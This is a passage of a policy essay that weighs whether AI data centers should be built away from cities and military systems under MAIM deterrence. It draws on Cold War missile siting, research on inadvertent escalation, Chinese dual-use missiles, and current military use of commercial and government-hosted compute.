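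Several critics doubt that threats of sabotage would stop a determined builder. MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both projects but had not halted either one in the exercises the essay describes, which it acknowledges are a small sample. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, raise a related objection, quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, that a state may have little reason to stop its project because it would then lose the program, which is about what it would lose in a maiming attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful against a state that kept racing, because it could push that state toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection.

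If the critics are right, there is less deterrence for a shield to undermine, so this argument against shields is weaker. The argument about crossfire is unaffected, because it assumes that deterrence has failed.

The conflict between shielding and MAIM also depends on which attacks remain possible. A rival that can covertly corrupt a training run can still pose much of the same threat to a shielded project. The conflict is worst when a project's networks are so secure that only missiles would work. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM might advise states against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that cyberattacks remain effective and rivals are less likely to resort to missiles.

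### Is the nuclear comparison accurate?

Hendrycks and colleagues present building away from cities as a lesson from the Cold War. They write that the superpowers deliberately placed missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers, but they cite no source, and the history is more mixed.

The proposals' best example of siting away from cities would be the Minuteman missile. In the 1960s the US Air Force put 1,000 of them in silos, most of them among the farms and ranches of the Great Plains. The small population was one attraction of the northern plains, but they were also within range of Soviet targets across the Arctic, far from Soviet submarines off the coasts, and close to air bases that could support the missiles.

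The Air Force chose differently for the larger Titan II. It put 54 missiles in three groups of 18 around Tucson, Wichita and Little Rock, where it already had air bases. Tucson had more than 200,000 residents in 1960, and a Soviet attack on the silos would have caught those residents in the kind of crossfire that Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid.

Command facilities fit the claim even less well. Minuteman launch crews did work in bunkers among the silos, but the Pentagon is across the river from Washington, the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers and missiles was just outside Omaha, and the Soviet General Staff worked in central Moscow.

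The superpowers also put some nuclear weapons near cities to defend them. The Soviet Union surrounded Moscow with nuclear-armed interceptors, and the ABM Treaty, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a model, allowed this. Under the treaty, each side could defend its capital and one missile field, until a 1974 protocol limited each to a single site. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, and the United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota.

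The US government had earlier planned a missile defense system called Sentinel (unrelated to the new American missile) with bases near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. Many residents objected to having nuclear weapons in their suburbs. In 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with a system called Safeguard, which mainly protected missile fields. He also had strategic reasons for the change, but the protests made the suburban bases much harder to justify politically. Local opposition might also lead a government to move data centers away from cities, whether or not it accepts MAIM.

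City avoidance, which MAIM recommends for data centers, concerns where to build likely targets, unlike the "no cities" policy from the same period, which concerned where to aim weapons. In a June 1962 speech at the University of Michigan, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's military forces and not at its civilians. He hoped this policy would give Moscow a reason to spare American cities in return. The two ideas are connected because an attacker can spare cities only if the targets it wants to hit are somewhere else. Even a Soviet commander who wanted to spare Tucson could hardly have destroyed the silos around it without exposing the city to fallout.

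A more basic problem with the comparison is that Schelling thought nuclear stability depended more on protecting the weapons than on protecting the people. The Minuteman silos were remote, but the Air Force also reinforced them heavily. Under MAIM, the data centers have to stay exposed to attack, while the people are supposed to be safe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr objects that MAIM therefore "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first.

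Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such objections that the nuclear parallel is only a teaching aid and that their argument rests on features of AI. This seems right for siting, since the case for keeping people away from a likely target doesn't need a Cold War precedent. Distance might even protect cities better with data centers than it did with missile silos, because a nuclear attack on the Great Plains would have spread fallout over cities hundreds of miles downwind, but a conventional strike on a data center would not.

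Remote sites can be dangerous too, because some are near nuclear forces. Montana, where developers plan one of the largest AI campuses, has Minuteman silos. Delaney notes that China seems unable to fire its longest-range missiles in a way the United States would recognize as non-nuclear. A missile aimed at a data center in Montana could therefore look like the start of an attack on the silos.

### Why would a threatened state follow the advice?

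A state that builds its data centers in a remote area gives up whatever protection a city would have provided. It has reason to do this if it thinks a city would not deter an attack, because the attack would then kill its own citizens as well as destroy the project. Voters may also object to living beside a target, as residents near the Sentinel sites did.

A state that trusts nearby civilians to shield its data centers has more reason to ignore the advice to build far from cities. Each state wants its own data centers to be safe and its rival's to be exposed. If only one state builds in remote areas, it makes its rival's threats more believable and gets nothing in return. Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem with missile defenses and solved it with a treaty that limited both sides and that each could monitor by satellite. Hendrycks and colleagues call for formal understandings against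 fortification, but they only advise states to build away from cities and don't propose that each state do so in exchange for the other doing the same.

The states most willing to build data centers far from cities are probably the ones that worry their rivals least. A government that only wants ordinary AI services takes little risk by doing so, since nobody has much reason to attack its data centers, while a government seeking dominance gains the most from the shield a city provides. Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as a sign of bad intentions. A city location would give rivals much weaker evidence of them, because companies have ordinary reasons to put data centers near their users, but few would bury one without expecting an attack.

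Governments also hear the opposite advice from people who worry about the same rivals. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes AI data centers as likely tempting targets for China and Russia and urges Western nations to secure them. A minister who took this seriously would struggle to explain to voters why the country's most valuable computers should stay easy to sabotage. Private companies also choose most of the sites, so a government that wanted data centers built away from cities would have to overrule some of them.

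### What MAIM's critics say about siting

Cities rarely come up in the debate about MAIM. MIRI and Mazarr don't discuss whether data centers should be near cities, and Hendrycks and Khoja don't return to the subject in their reply. But some of the criticisms of MAIM still affect the advice to build data centers far from cities.

According to MIRI, the plan for inspections is circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but without inspections it may not know which projects to threaten. It might have to threaten harmless data centers, or targets unrelated to AI, to get inspectors in. Espionage could help, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that observing a rival's progress reliably is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. If a rival can't tell a training project from a consumer service,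 it may attack both, so moving only the training project to the desert won't keep cities safe.

MIRI would prefer to draw the red line much earlier, for example when a state concentrates enough advanced chips in data centers to develop frontier AI, which would be easier to monitor. But the existence of a large training campus could then be enough to cross the line, however far the campus was from the nearest town.

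Mazarr recommends nearly the reverse of MAIM. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he would back up the promise by hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, similarly argues for deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Neither proposal calls for using civilians as cover, but hiding and dispersing data centers might increase mixing with civilian sites, because a small data center is easier to conceal among other commercial buildings than in a desert.

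Mazarr also repeats an argument he made earlier with two RAND colleagues, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If a rival had to destroy that many, building the few largest campuses in remote places would do little to protect the population. Building away from cities makes more sense if a handful of sites do most of the frontier training.

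Delaney, the only critic here who directly discusses siting, advises supporters of MAIM to put data centers in remote places, away from critical military or civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. Those who would rather see the United States race are advised to prepare to harden data centers, spread out training and threaten severe retaliation. Neither set of recommendations includes placing data centers among civilians. Delaney appears to have drawn much of this advice from *Superintelligence Strategy*, so it isn't independent support for building away from cities.

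Delaney is also unsure that MAIM will work as intended. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by six months or more, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent. A planner who accepted that estimate would have to choose data center sites without knowing whether anyone would threaten them.

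Delaney's advice to keep data centers apart from critical infrastructure is broader than advice to avoid cities. It may also be harder to follow, since hospitals and banks can depend on even a remote data center. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn, in a passage about losing control of AI, that essential infrastructure could become so dependent on AI that switching the AI off would cost too much.

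## Why might visible separation make deterrence more stable?

Visible separation would limit the harm a strike does, and it might also keep the attacked government from responding with war. This argument draws on research into how a conventional war could turn nuclear when neither side wants it to.

### Posen's account of inadvertent escalation

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, developed the idea late in the Cold War. His *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) looked at NATO's northern flank, where the Soviet Union based many of its missile submarines. In a conventional war, NATO would have hunted Soviet attack submarines to protect its own ships. Moscow might have lost missile submarines in the same hunt and concluded that NATO was trying to disarm it. Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) extended the argument to land, naval and air warfare. Pressure to use nuclear weapons could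 grow out of conventional fighting, without an accident or anyone wanting a nuclear war.

The Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* lists three main causes of inadvertent escalation that Posen identified: the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another; the fog of war, meaning commanders' ignorance of what is happening; and military doctrines that favor attacking.

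A government that moves military work into a well-guarded commercial data center may only want good computers, but a rival may think it is preparing for war. After a strike on it, officers may need hours to find out which systems have failed and why. If their plans depend on hitting the enemy early, they may not wait that long.

### How a government could misread a strike

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace applied the idea to command systems (the satellites, radars and transmitters that warn of attacks and carry orders). Many of them serve both nuclear and conventional forces. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that conventional weapons can increasingly reach these systems, even in space or far from any battlefield. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls a conventional strike on such a system an "incidental attack" if it aims only to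 weaken the enemy's conventional operations but also damages its nuclear command.

An attack on a shared data center could be incidental in a similar sense. If a rival bombs a building to delay a training run, and that building also hosts the network that shows the victim's army where enemy forces are, the army loses much of its view of the battlefield as well.

Acton gives four reasons why incidental attacks are becoming more likely and more harmful. Conventional weapons are improving, nuclear command relies more on dual-use systems, and military doctrines increasingly call for attacks on command systems. The United States has also kept fewer backups since the Cold War to save money. This last reason probably applies to data centers too, because an army that rents commercial computing to save money may also not pay for a second site. With a good backup, the army in the example would lose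 its network for only a few minutes.

**Misinterpreted warning** is Acton's term for mistaking a conventional attack for a sign that a nuclear one is coming. Washington might make this mistake if China attacked U.S. early-warning satellites to help conventional missiles get through.

In a chapter of Acton, Arbatov and colleagues' *Entanglement* (2017), Tong Zhao and Li Bin report that some Chinese experts expect Washington to understand the limited aim. The experts reason that China can't destroy America's huge nuclear arsenal, so it would make no military sense to try. Zhao and Li reply that Washington might still fear a small Chinese nuclear strike meant to frighten it into giving up.

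This mechanism fits AI compute best. If an attacker strikes a data center to stop a training run and also knocks out the army's battlefield network, the army sees what it would expect to see in the first minutes of an invasion. The attacker, like the Chinese experts, may assume that its limited aim is obvious. If the building had held only training chips, the network would still be working, and officers could use it to check whether an invasion was under way.

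Being able to check a warning may have mattered in 1995, when Russia detected a Norwegian research rocket on radar and thought it might be an American submarine-launched missile. According to Zhao and Li, many analysts believe Russia recognized its mistake because its early-warning satellites were working and helped clarify the situation.

**The damage-limitation window** refers to the fear of losing the ability to limit damage in a future nuclear war. American nuclear strategy includes plans to limit this damage by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting some of the rest. Acton and colleagues explain that this would require very sophisticated command systems, for example to find mobile missiles. If an enemy began destroying these systems during a conventional war, Washington might decide that it had to act before it lost the option, even if it didn't expect a nuclear attack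 soon.

In a preface added later, Acton stresses that he doesn't think damage limitation would work against Russia or China. But political leaders might not realize how ineffective it would be and might be reluctant to give it up. The mechanism applies to few data centers. It would probably apply to one that analyzed satellite images to find mobile missiles, but it wouldn't apply to one that trained a chatbot beside an army's payroll system.

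**Crisis instability** is the pressure to act because waiting might mean losing one's nuclear weapons. Acton and colleagues write that if the United States attacked Russian early-warning satellites, Moscow might begin preparing its long-range missiles to fire at very short notice. China might move its mobile missiles out of their bases for protection, and Washington could mistake this for preparation to use them.

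AI compute creates this danger in full only if nuclear forces depend on it, because a training cluster is not a weapon that a government can fire before losing it. A weaker version is possible with conventional forces. For example, a general who has lost one of two data centers used to select targets may want to launch the planned attacks while the other is still running.

Visible separation would also reduce the risk that an attacker hits the wrong target. Acton and colleagues warn that American forces might destroy a nuclear-armed Chinese missile because it looked like a conventional one. A rival choosing among similar data halls on one campus could make the same kind of mistake.

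Cyber operations can also be misread. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Acton warns that malicious code could spread by accident from conventional military systems to nuclear-related ones, and that a government could blame its main opponent for a third party's operation. Shared data centers may make both more likely, because many customers use the same equipment and many outsiders have reasons to break in.

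CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* applies the concern to AI. The American laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons now work with commercial AI companies. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. The classified weapons systems remain on closed networks, but much of the shared work takes place on less restricted ones. A spy who wanted only a company's model could appear to be investigating the nuclear arsenal, and the United States might retaliate for a theft it would otherwise have answered mildly or ignored. CSIS adds that this prospect could deter some thieves, though the mixing also makes any intrusion that does occur more dangerous.

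An equipment failure can also look like an attack. In 2010 a technical fault at F. E. Warren Air Force Base cut communications with 50 American nuclear missiles. Zhao and Li suggest that during a crisis, a government might blame a similar fault on an enemy it knows can disable its systems. MAIM would make this mistake easier to make, because rivals would be openly threatening sabotage. If a cooling system failed in a building that served only AI researchers, the failure would delay their work and prompt an angry investigation. If the failure also shut down an air-defense network, commanders would have little time to investigate.

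Separation can't prevent every misunderstanding. Chinese experts regard THAAD, an American missile defense system in South Korea, as a threat to China's nuclear deterrent, while Washington says it is there to stop North Korean missiles. According to Zhao and Li, China would see an attack on THAAD as an understandable way to restore the earlier balance, while the United States would see it as an extreme provocation. Similarly, a rival that bombed a remote AI training site might think it was only restoring a balance, but an owner that believed the site was harmless would see an unprovoked attack on its territory, however far the site was from any military system.

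### Did China mix its missiles as a shield?

China's missile forces are a case for testing whether a state has mixed important systems on purpose to deter attacks. Crews can quickly swap nuclear and conventional warheads on its intermediate-range DF-26 missile. Some other Chinese missiles come in nuclear and conventional versions that look alike. An American commander trying to destroy only conventional missiles might therefore destroy nuclear ones.

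In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Talmadge (2017) argues that a conventional war could lead China to reasonably fear for its nuclear deterrent. China might then see limited nuclear use as its least bad option, despite its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Talmadge also thinks the Chinese military probably sees "some strategic advantage" in mixing its conventional and nuclear forces, because the danger of nuclear escalation may discourage the United States from going to war.

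David Logan examined this explanation in the article *Are They Reading Schelling in Beijing?*, which he summarizes in The China Story's *China's Missile Forces*. If mixing were a deliberate strategy, Chinese strategists would probably write about the risk of escalation and how to exploit it. Logan finds that they give the risk little attention and often praise the practical benefits of mixing. One official at China's National Defense University welcomes the "resource savings" that dual-use missiles offer. Logan concludes that the mixing grew out of the missile force's organizational interests.

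Zhao and Li reach a similar conclusion from Chinese documents, interviews and a closed meeting with senior experts. They find "no hard evidence" that China mixed its nuclear and conventional forces as a shield, and think engineering and logistical convenience mattered most. They add that Chinese strategists care much more about protecting nuclear forces than conventional ones, so risking nuclear missiles to protect conventional missiles would make little sense.

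This evidence is limited because, according to Zhao and Li, the Chinese system compartmentalizes information, and experts who meet foreigners may not know how the nuclear forces operate. The planners who did know may have had reasons they never published. Even so, the two studies used different evidence and both found an organizational or practical origin, while Talmadge's claim is about what Beijing probably believes.

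Convenience may explain why the mixture began, but not why it continues. Zhao and Li say that China is now discovering the protective value of mixing. Chinese experts told them that separation might make an enemy "more comfortable" about attacking the conventional forces.

Ignorance has also become a weaker explanation. A 2025 article by Nathan McQuarrie, excerpted in HotAir's *Why China Has Not Acted on Western Warnings* (2025), cites nuclear analyst Fiona Cunningham's view that Chinese nuclear specialists are now well aware of the danger. China has also deployed more types and greater numbers of nuclear weapons in the past decade than ever before, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

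Analysts also disagree about how mixed China's nuclear and conventional missile forces are. Logan calls them moderately entangled, because open sources suggest that they have separate lines of command. But the Pentagon's 2019 report on China warns that attacks on command centers for conventional missiles could inadvertently damage China's nuclear command and create "use-or-lose pressures," according to a passage quoted in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*. Zhao and Li doubt that outsiders can settle the question.

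Misjudging the motive for mixing can be dangerous. Logan warns in The China Story that if American officials think China mixed its forces deliberately, they may take greater risks because they expect China to have prepared for the consequences. If China never considered the consequences, it will be less prepared and more likely to assume the worst. A rival might make the same mistake with a data center, attacking it on the assumption that the owner had planned for the loss of its military tenants, when a procurement office had simply chosen the cheapest supplier.

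The Soviet Union also put nuclear and conventional forces together for economic and administrative reasons, according to the Russian chapter of *Entanglement* and Peczeli and Bahney (2021). Peczeli and Bahney consider shared bases less dangerous than threats to shared command systems. They also see a contradiction in major powers' aims. A government wants its rivals to believe that hitting a mixed base could lead to nuclear war, but it also wants to be free not to start one if the base is hit.

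If they are right about command systems, moving a data center out of a city would save lives but do little to prevent a misunderstanding, and moving the army's network out of the data center would do more to prevent one.

### Why restraint has to be rewarded

A threat deters only if its target expects to be better off by complying. Thomas Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" works only with an implied promise not to shoot someone who stops. In *The Changing Global Politics of Nuclear Weapons*, a report with recommendations for Taiwan, Hunter likewise tells policymakers that deterrence requires assurances as well as threats.

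MAIM depends on such a promise, because a builder has to expect that if it gives up a dangerous project, its rival will not attack its other data centers. But the rival can keep its promise only if it can tell that the builder has stopped the project.

A mixed site makes it hard for a government to prove that it has stopped a dangerous training run. Suppose it ends the run but keeps using the building for military intelligence. It can't let a rival's inspectors enter the building or study the computer records, because they would learn military secrets. From outside, the rival still sees a guarded building that uses as much electricity as before, so it can't tell whether the government is telling the truth.

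The earlier model of the builder's choice shows how this could undo deterrence. At the exposed site, where the builder lost 60 if an attack succeeded, its expected payoff was −28 for racing and 0 for holding back. Those figures assumed that the rival would never attack a builder that had stopped.

Now suppose the rival can't tell whether the builder has stopped, and has a 50 percent chance of disabling the site even if it has. Holding back is then worth −30, slightly less than racing, so the builder races. With these invented figures, the threat no longer deters racing once the chance of losing the site despite holding back rises above about 47 percent. A more frightening threat doesn't help if builders that hold back have just as much to fear from it.

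A government can more easily show that a data center is harmless if the site is separate, because it can let inspectors see the civilian chips without exposing its military network. Separation alone doesn't prove the site is harmless, since the chips could still train a dangerous model.

The attacker also has to offer an assurance, because after a strike the victim needs some reason to believe that no more are coming. The attacker's claim that it targeted only the training site is easier to believe if nothing else was damaged. If the strike also shut down an air-defense network, the attacker would be asking the victim to show restraint while its air defenses were down.

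Some governments reject the premise that openness makes them safer. Zhao and Li contrast the Western view that an adversary should understand one's intentions with Chinese military thinking under Mao, which favored keeping the enemy as uncertain as possible. A weaker state has some reason for secrecy, because a stronger one could use accurate information to plan an attack. An assurance is therefore most useful to a state that believes its rival would leave a harmless site alone.

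### How much would mixing have to reduce strikes?

Suppose that a strike on a separate site does 10 units of harm and a strike on a mixed site does 100, because it also kills residents or cuts off hospitals. Expected harm is the chance of a strike multiplied by the harm it would do. Mixing lowers expected harm only if

m × 100 < s × 10

where m is the chance of a strike on the mixed site and s is the chance of a strike on the separate one. The chance therefore has to fall more than tenfold. If it is 20 percent for the separate site, it must be below 2 percent for the mixed one.

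| Site | Chance of a strike | Harm from a strike | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Mixed, strikes cut by half | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Mixed, strikes cut tenfold | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| Mixed, strikes cut twentyfold | 1% | 100 | 1 |

In this example, the shield makes expected harm five times as high even though it prevents half of all strikes, which would be a remarkable success for a deterrent.

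With the figures used in the earlier model of the attacker's decision, mixing deterred only rivals that valued stopping the project at 187.5 or less. For mixing to cut strikes more than tenfold, over nine in ten of the rivals willing to attack the remote site would have to be in that group. That may be realistic for a site that annoys its neighbors but doesn't frighten them. It is much less likely for a project that rivals think could give its owner control of the world, because many of them would value stopping it at far more than 187.5.

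A government may choose mixing even when it raises expected harm. If officials count only the lost chips and months of training, a strike on either site is about equally bad for them, so any reduction in strikes looks like a gain. Residents bear most of the extra harm, and a government that fully counted their deaths would need the tenfold reduction in strikes to justify mixing.

The threshold depends on the harm ratio, which varies from site to site. Attacking a data center with one small military tenant in an empty desert might do only twice as much harm as attacking a separate one, so mixing would need to prevent just over half of the strikes. Near a large city, the ratio could be well over ten.

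### Would separation make strikes more likely?

Defenders of mixing can reply that the chance of a strike on a separate site is not fixed at 20 percent. A leader who would never bomb a city might order a "clean" strike on a desert campus. Chinese experts expressed the same worry about their country's missiles. Their view deserves some weight because China would be the likely target, though they may also have wanted to defend an arrangement that suited China for other reasons.

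The reply has theoretical support. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* uses a formal model in which a conventional war can escalate into a nuclear exchange by accident. This risk makes war worse for everyone. If the defender's main problem is imposing enough costs on a challenger, the risk adds to those costs, and the defender can deter with fewer conventional forces. But in other cases in the model, the risk means that a state needs more conventional forces. The risk could also weaken deterrence for the owner of a data center, because its threat to retaliate is harder to believe if retaliation might lead to the destruction of its own cities.

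*Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, questions whether mixing is as dangerous as its critics say. It notes that the United States and other countries have attacked systems able to carry nuclear weapons without causing a nuclear war. It also suggests that leaders may decide that attacking such systems is "simply too risky." But if past strikes show that the danger is small, a well-informed attacker has less reason to fear it, and the shield protects less. Leaders who overestimate the danger could still be deterred, but a shield that depends on this becomes weaker each time somebody attacks without disastrous results.

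A limited strike on a separate site may also escalate. The victim could retaliate out of anger or to discourage a second attack. To reach a campus deep inside a large country, an attacker might first disable some of the radars and air defenses in the way. If those radars also warn of nuclear attacks, the attacker would have hit both the data center and part of the country's nuclear command system, even though the government had separated them.

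The harm calculation can include the risk of a wider war. Suppose that such a war would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a strike on the mixed site has a 30 percent chance of starting one, as in the earlier model. The total expected harm from the strike is then 100 + 300 = 400 units. The total for the separate site depends on how well separation contains the conflict.

| How well separation contains a strike | Chance of a wider war after a strike on the separate site | Expected harm from that strike | Mixing is better if it cuts the chance of a strike from 20% to below |
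|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 10% | 10 + 100 = 110 | 5.5% |
| Poorly | 25% | 10 + 250 = 260 | 13% |

Mixing has to prevent almost three-quarters of strikes to be worthwhile if separation contains the conflict well, but only a little over a third if separation contains it poorly. The case for separation therefore depends heavily on how the attacked government would respond to the loss of a remote site. A government that regarded its AI project as essential to its survival might respond to that loss much as it would to an attack on its army.

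## How mixed is AI compute today, and is any of it mixed on purpose?

Vogt and Kollars report for the Modern War Institute that developers plan to build 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* describes one of the biggest plans, a 10-gigawatt data center at a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio. But some of the largest AI sites are in or beside cities. The distances and populations below are approximate.

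| Site | Size | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus data centers, Memphis, Tennessee | About 1 gigawatt for the larger one | Inside a city of 600,000 |
| OpenAI's first Stargate campus, Abilene, Texas | 1.2 gigawatts planned | Edge of a city of 130,000, 150 miles west of Fort Worth |
| Meta's Hyperion, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 2 gigawatts planned, with room for 5 | Farmland 30 miles east of Monroe, a city of under 50,000 |
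| Former Portsmouth enrichment plant, Ohio | 10 gigawatts planned | Rural, 70 miles south of Columbus |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put its first cluster in Memphis because an empty appliance factory there saved it from constructing a building. The company said it had the cluster running in 122 days. Though xAI had this simpler reason for choosing the location, Memphis comes closest to what a state would choose if it wanted neighbors as a shield.

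The Abilene data center has civilian neighbors and is in the same city as Dyess Air Force Base, a bomber base. A missile aimed at the data center might look like an attack on the bombers until it landed. That ambiguity could matter in a war whether or not OpenAI and its partners intended it.

### Military work in commercial data centers

The Pentagon buys commercial cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract worth up to $9 billion that it awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. Orders totaled more than $3.9 billion by the end of the last fiscal year, according to Perez's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*. The Department of the Navy has placed orders with all four companies. The Missile Defense Agency placed an order with Amazon worth about $398 million, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense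 Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026).

Whether these orders can put military data on the same servers as civilian data depends on the data's "impact level." The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the contract, sets the rules for each level in its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). At Level 4, military and civilian customers can share physical servers if software keeps their data apart. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified systems, and Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Both levels require hardware separate from that used by customers outside the federal government. A DISA official quoted in AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* says most JWCC work is at Levels 5 and 6.

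But separate hardware can be in a shared building. Below Level 6, DISA's separation rules don't take the building into account. Under certain conditions, the agency treats a locked cage or a few locked cabinets inside a commercial data center as an extension of a military base. Level 6 systems need a facility approved for classified work, but a company can own that facility.

The rules are meant to stop other customers from reading military data, and they do little to protect against missiles or power cuts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* claims that the boundary between civilian computing and military command has "effectively vanished." That is too strong for the servers, given the rules for Levels 5 and 6, but it may be fair for the power supply and cooling. The number of buildings with both civilian and military customers is not public. DISA requires companies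 to tell the Pentagon everywhere its data might be stored, but a rival has to spy or guess to find those locations.

Other rules limit which countries can host military data. DISA requires the data to stay under exclusive American jurisdiction so that foreigners can't seize or misuse it. The procurement rule *Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas* keeps it in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorizes another location. Amazon's data center in Bahrain would therefore not ordinarily hold Pentagon data, despite what Iranian state media claimed after the drone strikes in March 2026. However, an official could have authorized an exception that outsiders don't know about.

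Israel's armed forces have used commercial clouds too. Under Project Nimbus, a contract for about $1.2 billion signed in 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government from data centers in Israel. The military is a potential customer, although Google says the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

In August 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the following month. If the reports are right, an attack on that archive would have hit a country that wasn't fighting. The Israeli military said publicly that it used commercial clouds because it needed more capacity. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who led its central computing unit, said in 2024 that the military's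 own systems had become overloaded after the invasion of Gaza.

### Commercial data centers on military bases

The U.S. Army is also bringing commercial data centers onto its land. Its *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) announces exclusive negotiations with two companies. The investment firm Carlyle would build on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the developer CyrusOne on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* puts the expected cost at $2 billion per site.

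The Army would receive computing power in exchange for the land, and the developers could sell what the Army doesn't need commercially, according to Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*. Each site would serve both military and civilian customers from inside a military base. DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers at Fort Bliss* reports that the Army was considering 50-year leases, so the arrangement could outlast several changes in military strategy.

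Fort Bliss borders El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000. Dugway is in the desert about 85 miles southwest of Salt Lake City. Task & Purpose's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* reported that a proposed parcel at Fort Hood, Texas, was within half a mile of residential and commercial property, and that several at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, were within half a mile of civilian housing. The Air Force has offered land at five bases, including Davis-Monthan in Tucson, which it once surrounded with Titan II missiles.

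The program is growing. In November 2026 the Army invited companies to build on nine bases. Proposals must include a power plant, but a data center is optional, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). The Army seems to want electricity at least as much as computing.

### The nuclear sites and laboratories

The Department of Energy, which owns the American nuclear weapons complex, is also leasing land to AI companies. It listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and chose four that July: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Ohio project followed in March 2026.

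The Paducah uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky closed in 2013. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) describes a 1.8-gigawatt campus planned for the site, about ten miles from a city of 27,000. The Department of Energy expects the campus to create about 600 permanent jobs (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026), so a strike could kill many workers even though the site is remote. Any surplus electricity would go to the regional grid, so people far from the campus would depend to some extent on its power plant.

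Savannah River and Oak Ridge have a closer connection to nuclear weapons. Savannah River still processes tritium, a gas used in American warheads, and a plant at Oak Ridge makes uranium parts for them. Nuclear News' *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* (2026) reports that the nuclear weapons agency chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate the Savannah River lease. These reservations are large, so a data center could be miles from the weapons work. An attacker would still have to persuade Washington that its missiles were meant only for the data center. However, losing a tritium plant wouldn't disable early-warning systems or stop orders from reaching missile crews.

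The weapons laboratories' AI work may create a more direct link to nuclear command. In one essay, CSIS reports that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories are developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control, but it doesn't say that commercial data centers run these tools or that nuclear commanders use them.

The nuclear connection might deter some hackers, as CSIS argues, but it would also make any intrusion more dangerous. CSIS adds that as the laboratories become harder to penetrate, hackers have more reason to target their partners. The government plans an American Science Cloud that would share laboratory data with companies and universities, some of which will have weaker security. A hacker could steal valuable data from one of them without entering a weapons laboratory's network, so the nuclear connection may change where theft happens more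 than how often. CSIS treats deterrence as a possible effect of the partnerships, but the reason it gives for them is scientific: AI companies need high-quality data, and the laboratories have decades of it, plus supercomputers that can generate more.

### Who else uses the building

Civilians depend most on ordinary cloud data centers. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Far fewer people depend from hour to hour on a data center that only trains models, so civilian dependence may give the least protection to the sites a rival would most want to destroy.

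Many companies also rent space in buildings they don't own, which the industry calls colocation. Shah and Feldman (2026) say in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation accounts for over 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. In Southeast Asia, where space is scarce, an American company could be training a model inches from a Chinese company's servers.

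Shah and Feldman think this helps Chinese spies, and they are probably right. It also makes the Chinese company's servers a kind of hostage, since a Chinese missile that hit the building would destroy them. Neither company chose the building for this reason, and they may not know they share it.

### China and the Gulf

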